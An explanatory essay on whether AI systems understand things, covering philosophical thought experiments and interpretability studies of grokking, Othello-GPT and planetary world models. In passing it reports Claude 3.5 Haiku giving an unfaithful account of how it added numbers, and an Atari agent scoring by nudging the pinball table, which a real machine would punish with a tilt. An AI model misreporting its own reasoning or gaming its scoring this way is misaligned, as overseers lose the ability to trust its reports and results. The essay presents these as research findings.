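A network that predicts a protein's shape can help a biologist understand why a drug binds to that protein. Whether the network itself understands anything about proteins is a separate question, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "understand". *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the choices behind these disagreements without defending any one definition. It starts from the common idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected.

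### Which system, and what is it meant to understand?

Every claim about machine understanding has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is what it understands. S might be language models in general, one trained model, a trained model with access to tools, or a model together with the person prompting it. If a model can solve geometry problems only when a person breaks them into steps, the model and the person together may understand geometry even if the model alone does not.

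What the model is supposed to understand matters just as much. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s might have understood who would die under the usual treatment but not who would die without it. Saying that such a network "understands pneumonia" hides this difference.

On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what is inside the system, such as a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

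### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues compare these accounts using two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the time in a table of past observations. The other calculates the distance from

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\, t^2$$

where $t$ is the time and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a particular test, the table gives the right answer 83% of the time and the equation only 76%, because the equation ignores air resistance.

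If understanding is just scoring well on the test, the table understands falling objects better. Someone who thinks the score is only evidence of understanding can still think the equation understands them better, because it contains the relationship between time and distance. People can therefore disagree about which program understands more even when they agree on every fact about both.

An ability-based account can also favour the equation if it counts performance on new cases. Suppose the table has an entry for each whole second. For 2.5 seconds, the equation gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres, but the table has no entry.

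The comparison is less one-sided if we consider history. If the table's entries are real measurements, they record how particular objects fell through air, which the equation leaves out. The table might then have a narrow understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. Presumably neither program has conscious experience, so that doesn't distinguish them.

### How much performance can show

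The idea that understanding is a kind of ability has a long history. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word lies in how people use it, which suggests that anyone who uses a word properly understands it. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its written conversation from a person's. AI researchers similarly rank models by test scores, although they usually treat the scores as evidence of some wider ability.

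A high test score may not show that a model understands a subject if the test was designed for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who can answer the questions can usually do many other things lawyers do, but these abilities may not go together in a language model.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The table covers every possible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine has a reply to any new question within that limit. The machine would seem intelligent, but Block thought it would lack any real intelligence.

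The best reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). A real system that responds sensibly to new conversations must therefore use a more compact method than a table. Block's example still counts against the view that understanding is nothing more than good performance, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a real system that performs well understands.

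By late 2026, the models' achievements went far beyond exams. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how, in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of that hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. The title ironically uses "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models coined in 2021. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls a central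 algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Nobody had found these proofs before, so no system could have looked them up. On an ability-based account, they are strong evidence of mathematical understanding. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof achieves, it combined claims from all over the paper into an answer. People also associate being able to explain a proof with understanding it.

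The proofs do not settle the question for someone with a model-based account of understanding. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but it does not show whether the model found the steps through a general grasp of the subject or by trying huge numbers of combinations of known techniques. Any understanding might also belong to the models together with Alpöge and the proof-checking software, rather than to the models alone. For someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, even a very difficult theorem does not show whether its author was conscious.

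### The Chinese room

In a 1980 thought experiment, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass Chinese messages into the room. The person follows the instructions, which rely only on the shapes of the characters, and sends back suitable replies. To the people outside, the room seems to contain someone who understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand Chinese either, since it does only what the person in the room does.

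The most common reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the person and the book together might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand a language that none of its cells understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the whole book, work outdoors and still not understand any Chinese. But even then, the instructions would be separate from everything else the person knows. The person might give an excellent reply to a question about rice without connecting the character for rice with the bowl of rice on the table. This shows that the person lacks something, but the memorised instructions could still amount to a second system with its own understanding.

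The story also doesn't specify what the instructions are. If the book only lists replies, it is Block's table. If it includes steps for working out the grammar of each message and keeping track of what the conversation is about, it is more like the equation, and on a model-based account, it could count as understanding.

The argument may appeal to people partly because a Chinese speaker has a conscious sense of what the messages mean, and the person in the room doesn't. Experience does seem important for understanding some things. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. But the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands, as people's overconfidence in judging a classifier from heatmaps suggests.

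Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps people can form an accurate internal model of love only by having been in love, but the understanding is the model itself. This seems plausible, and it would explain why experience matters much more for love or grief than for falling objects. It would also leave open whether a machine could acquire the same model in some other way. There is no accepted way to measure experience, so anyone who thinks understanding requires it can't yet test a machine for understanding.

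### Form and meaning

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because text contains only the form of expressions. They define meaning as the relation between that form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to the messages of two stranded English speakers until it can predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

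The objection concerns the system's history, which does seem to matter in some cases. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the people who prepared the training data gave it to pictures of strawberries, not because of anything in the number itself.

But the same reasoning supports the strongest reply to Bender and Koller. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people can talk about him because they learned the name from others, in a chain that goes back to people who met him. A language model learns the name from texts in the same chain, so its output may refer to Napoleon too. Many models also train on images, or on people's judgements of their answers, which gives them further connections to the world.

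This reply shows at most that a model's words can be about things, not that the model understands those things. A person can refer to quarks while knowing almost nothing about them. The bear example is a prediction about ability, and it now looks like the weaker part of the argument, because systems that learned mostly from text can solve many problems that are new to them.

### Concepts, facts and principles

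Some sceptics think language models are in effect Block's machine on a smaller scale, with shallow word statistics in place of the full table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* with a largely model-based account that distinguishes three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, describes it without naming it, or shows a picture of it. A feature for bridges in general would also respond to these inputs, so the researchers checked that this one reaches its highest activations only for the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether the model uses the feature, they held it at ten times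 its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't always recover a model's own features, but this result shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts through facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. In a simplified picture, the model stores this fact as a large weight from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco. The connections can also be temporary, as when a model tracks the pieces during a board game.

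A model has principled understanding when it replaces many separate facts with one procedure that produces them all. The main example is a small network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and later learned a general method for adding.

The look-up table for falling objects clearly has no principled understanding, but whether it reaches the second tier is less obvious, because a weight that connects the bridge to San Francisco is a lot like a table entry. However, the model's bridge feature responds to both "Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in SF", so both phrases lead to the same fact, whereas a table with an entry for only the first returns nothing for the second. The second tier therefore depends on the first. The falling-object table accepts only a number of seconds and has no concepts to connect, so it doesn't reach any of the tiers.

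The equation is a harder case. It contains a principle that covers every fall, but no concept of a ball, the ground or a second. Beckmann and Queloz present the tiers as a hierarchy, each building on the one below, yet the equation seems to have the top tier without the lower ones. They also say a model achieves principled understanding by discovering a rule. If a programmer typed the equation in, the discovery was the programmer's. So their account must either treat the tiers as three kinds of connection that can occur separately, or add a requirement about how a model acquired its rule.

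A model that reaches the highest tier on some tasks still uses simpler methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general procedures, many of which run at the same time. For example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than an equally valid one that apples are fruits.

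People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than models at overriding them and at looking for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that a model's broad success is not enough reason to trust it, because the success may not come from the parts that understand. They also distinguish learning a principle in training from working one out on the spot for a new problem, and considered language models weak at the second. The new construction in the Unique Games proof suggests that this weakness is less general than it seemed in 2025.

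### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately modest standard that could apply to people, machines and even organisations. A system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
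- Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the terms of the model with the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For the equation, the bridge principles are that $t$ stands for seconds on a clock and $d$ for metres fallen. These principles have to be built into the system and operate automatically. Otherwise, an observer could make almost any machine seem to understand something by choosing a convenient interpretation of its output afterwards.

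The second condition excludes the look-up table. Freeborn explains memorisation in terms of compression. Let $L(D)$ be the length of a plain list of the data, $L(H)$ the length of a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of the details that the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

Suppose we measure 1,000 falls and each distance takes 20 bits to write down. The table needs 20,000 bits. If the equation takes 500 bits and each correction for air resistance takes 8, the total is 8,500 bits. Doubling the number of measurements doubles the length of the table but doesn't lengthen the equation.

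Freeborn also requires predictions to stay about the same when irrelevant details change, because a system might compress an accidental pattern in its data. The table passes this test for details it doesn't record, such as the colour of the ball, so it is ruled out mainly because it fails the compression requirement.

The equation meets the conditions if it is accurate enough for its purpose. It is accurate enough for a steel ball dropped from a table, but not for a feather. Its 76% on the test therefore doesn't disqualify it by itself, though it limits what the equation can help anyone understand.

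On this account, understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could use his lists of Mars's past positions to predict where it would be in the near future. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an elliptical orbit, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of gravity. Each successive model was more compact and covered more cases.

Freeborn tested how much of Kepler's work neural networks could reproduce by training two systems on Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations and captured some real regularities, such as the planet's periodic backward motion, but it did not represent an orbit. The other had Kepler's geometry built in, so training only had to set the orbit's parameters. It estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far the orbit departs from a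 circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the second result may owe much to the built-in geometry.

In another example, whether a system meets the fourth condition depends on what counts as part of it. A network learned the shape of a ring doughnut from 262,144 points in space, each with a number related to its position relative to the surface. Nobody gave it any information about holes, but the surface it learned had exactly one. A separate program extracted this surface so that its holes could be counted. If that program is part of the system, the system can derive the number of holes and meets the condition. If the program is only the researcher's instrument, the network contains the information but doesn't derive anything from it. Freeborn's paper describes the extraction step in both ways.

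Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often have real understanding, but that it is usually fractured. A typical network combines many local rules, each reliable for some inputs, and has no small set of principles that covers them all. Its internal variables also rarely match the natural variables of the phenomenon it models. Gary Marcus trained a small network on a few even numbers to output the number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

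Training tends to produce such patchworks because they are easy to find and good enough. Once the error is low, the network gains little from replacing many local rules with a general one, unless something else in the training favours simpler solutions. This would help explain why a model can do well on a difficult task but fail at an easy one. People's understanding is often fractured too. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and might well miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

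The four conditions do not require a system to represent causes. A network that had learned the asthma pattern could meet all four for the property "who dies under current treatment", since the pattern was compact and held for new patients in the same hospitals. Freeborn mentions a stricter version that would require correct predictions about the effects of interventions. The network would fail this version because its predictions would be wrong if a hospital sent asthmatics home.

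Freeborn thinks language models need separate treatment because they have two possible targets, language itself and the world it describes. A model might learn the grammar of medical English perfectly and still contain no accurate information about bones or teeth.

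## What does evidence from inside models show about their understanding?

A model that has learned how something works can get the same test score as one that relies on a shortcut. Researchers who looked inside models with good scores have sometimes found a shortcut, and sometimes a general method that nobody had taught the model.

### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were very accurate on horses. Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse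 photographs had a tag naming their source. The test photographs had the same tags, so relying on them did not lower the classifier's score.

A heatmap can highlight a watermark that a classifier ignores, so the researchers also edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident about horses but hardly affected the deep network. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Such shortcuts are named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioners.

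Few people have time to study thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a program that sorts them into groups. It makes a heatmap for every image of a class and builds a matrix of how similar the heatmaps are to one another. The matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise its structure, indicate how many groups there are. Four completely separate groups would give four eigenvalues of zero. Real groups overlap, so distinct groups show up as a few eigenvalues near zero, with a large gap before the next one. A person then looks at each group to see what its heatmaps have in common.

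SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which used padding to recognise aeroplanes. Software had added the padding to make the photographs square, and it was usually plain blue around aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they checked the heatmaps by eye. SpRAy can find only shortcuts that change which parts of the image the heatmap highlights. A classifier that recognised horses by colour alone might produce the same heatmaps as one that recognised their shape.

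Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut can depend on what the model is supposed to understand. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that scored better than people at an Atari pinball game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because it had learned to nudge the table to keep the ball rolling over a scoring switch. This strategy reflected something true about the program, but a real pinball machine would have tilted and ended the game.

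### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how a small transformer does clock arithmetic. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

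The network adds by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network does the same with 113 positions. It first represents each number $a$ by the two values $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two numbers, the attention layer and the ordinary units combine their points using two identities from school trigonometry:

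$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

To read off the answer, the final weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for all others, but one circle does not separate the answers well. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full circle. The network uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score only 1.4.

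The researchers first suspected that the network used this method when they saw regular waves in its weights and activations. They tested this by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Formulas that each used the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 ordinary units. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values did not change the accuracy.

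Beckmann and Queloz use this kind of network as their main example of principled understanding. The network's training also shows that a network may have learned more than its test score reflects. The circular method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. Its accuracy jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

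Networks with different designs or training settings can learn different methods for the same task, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers can also miss a method by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply in clock arithmetic had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they looked this way because researchers had used an analysis suited to addition. The networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. With remainders after dividing by 7, for example, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents to get 3⁵, whose remainder is 5, the same as the remainder of 12.

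The circular method also appears in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does clock arithmetic with pictures. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and proposes that the models add by a similar method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circles and also works out which month comes six months after August.

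### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one route produces a rough estimate that the sum is near 92. Another works out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

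When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the sum in this longer conversation too and found the same two routes as before, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. A model that explains a method well therefore knows the method but may not have used it.

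The model uses its memorised fact about 6 and 9 in many situations that don't look like sums. For example, the same feature is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A look-up table of sums could not have done this arithmetic, because the reference contained no plus sign.

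### A board the model never saw

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, sometimes many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. The moves were random but legal, and the training included no rules or pictures of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% after the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

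To test whether the model represented the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This worked only with probes that had a hidden layer. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time.

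In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation by labelling each Othello disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled this way.

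Both teams then tested whether the model uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square, for example black instead of white. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The training data contained no such boards, so the model must have worked out the moves from the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer.

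The model's internal board does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. With few empty squares left, the model may also use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Changing the internal board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and the simpler rules.

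### Why reading information from activations is not enough

The probes alone could not have shown that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. Suppose one unit in a lender's network stores each applicant's age, but every weight leading out of that unit is 0. A probe could read the age perfectly, yet the stored age would have no effect on any decision.

A probe may also compute the information itself. The position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from activations that did no more than store the moves. Researchers use several controls to reduce this risk:

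- They train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did, or directly on the input. If it does as well there, the trained model need not have computed anything.
- They use a linear probe, which can do little computation of its own.
- They train the probe on shuffled labels, to find out how well it scores when there is nothing real to learn.
- They test it under conditions that did not occur in its training data.

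A probe that passes these controls is good evidence that the model has computed something, but researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output to find out whether the model uses it. They can delete the information to test whether the model needs it, or delete everything else to test whether it is enough. Replacing it with something specific, as in the Othello experiments, is often the most informative test. Othello-GPT's predictions after the changes matched the legal moves on the new board. If the changes had only damaged the model, its predictions would have become worse in no particular way.

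### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law behind it. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force of gravity on each planet. If the model had already learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

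$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model predicted the force poorly. A program used to find formulas that fitted these predictions produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance.

They also tested models trained on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled games, and checked whether it treated games alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than one that had never learned the game, which scored 0.71. When they trained a model to output the board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but the same legal moves.

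This is consistent with the earlier Othello results. Li and colleagues showed that a model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues showed that such models don't reliably use that representation when they learn something new. A person who understands a game can usually do both.

Two papers from February 2026 dispute the planetary result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the way Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the model was given no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, in a simpler simulation with a single planet, and varied how many past positions the model received. When it received 100, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from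 the activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only two, the reverse was true. They call the models with long inputs Keplerian and those with short inputs Newtonian.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that receives only the last two positions already has everything else in this formula, so the acceleration is the one thing it has to work out. The Keplerian model also predicted orbits more accurately, so training a model only to predict well may steer it away from Newton's account. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not test whether changing the force inside the model changed its predictions.

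Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the experiment and read the force from the model with a linear probe, without changing the model. In new conditions, the readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After the extra training, the model's own force predictions correlated at only 0.05. All the examples in that training had a star of the same mass, and information about the planet's speed and distance weakened inside the model.

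Extra training can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues used linear probes on models that predicted a simulated supernova badly, and found almost no information about its energy. After extra training to predict that energy, the correlation rose to 0.71. The training had apparently added new information instead of revealing what was already in the model.

These are good reasons not to rely on extra training alone, but they don't show that the original model used Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force. The force also depends strongly on distance, so the probe may partly have been detecting the planet's distance from its star. An experiment like the one on Othello could settle the question by changing the force inside the model and checking whether the planet's predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

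### Good results from an inaccurate world model

Even a perfect record of the current situation doesn't guarantee that a model knows what will happen next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Each system has an encoder, which turns observations into an internal state $z_t$, and a world model $\hat{f}$, which predicts the next state after an action $a_t$. The researchers call a world model faithful if the internal state preserves everything about the real one and if

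$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

This means that predicting the next internal state gives the same result as letting the machine move and then encoding its new state. To show why both conditions matter, the researchers built a system whose internal state was an exact copy of the machine's state, then added errors to its predictions. A probe could still read the current state perfectly, but the system controlled the machine less well as the errors grew.

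They then tested three leading kinds of system. Some controlled their machines very well even though their world models' predictions became inaccurate after only a few steps. To find out how, they removed the parts of one system, TD-MPC2, that choose actions and estimate future rewards, and planned its actions using only the world model. Versions with accurate world models did as well as before, but versions with inaccurate ones, which had learned to control the cart or a pendulum from camera images, did much worse because their skill had come mainly from the removed parts.
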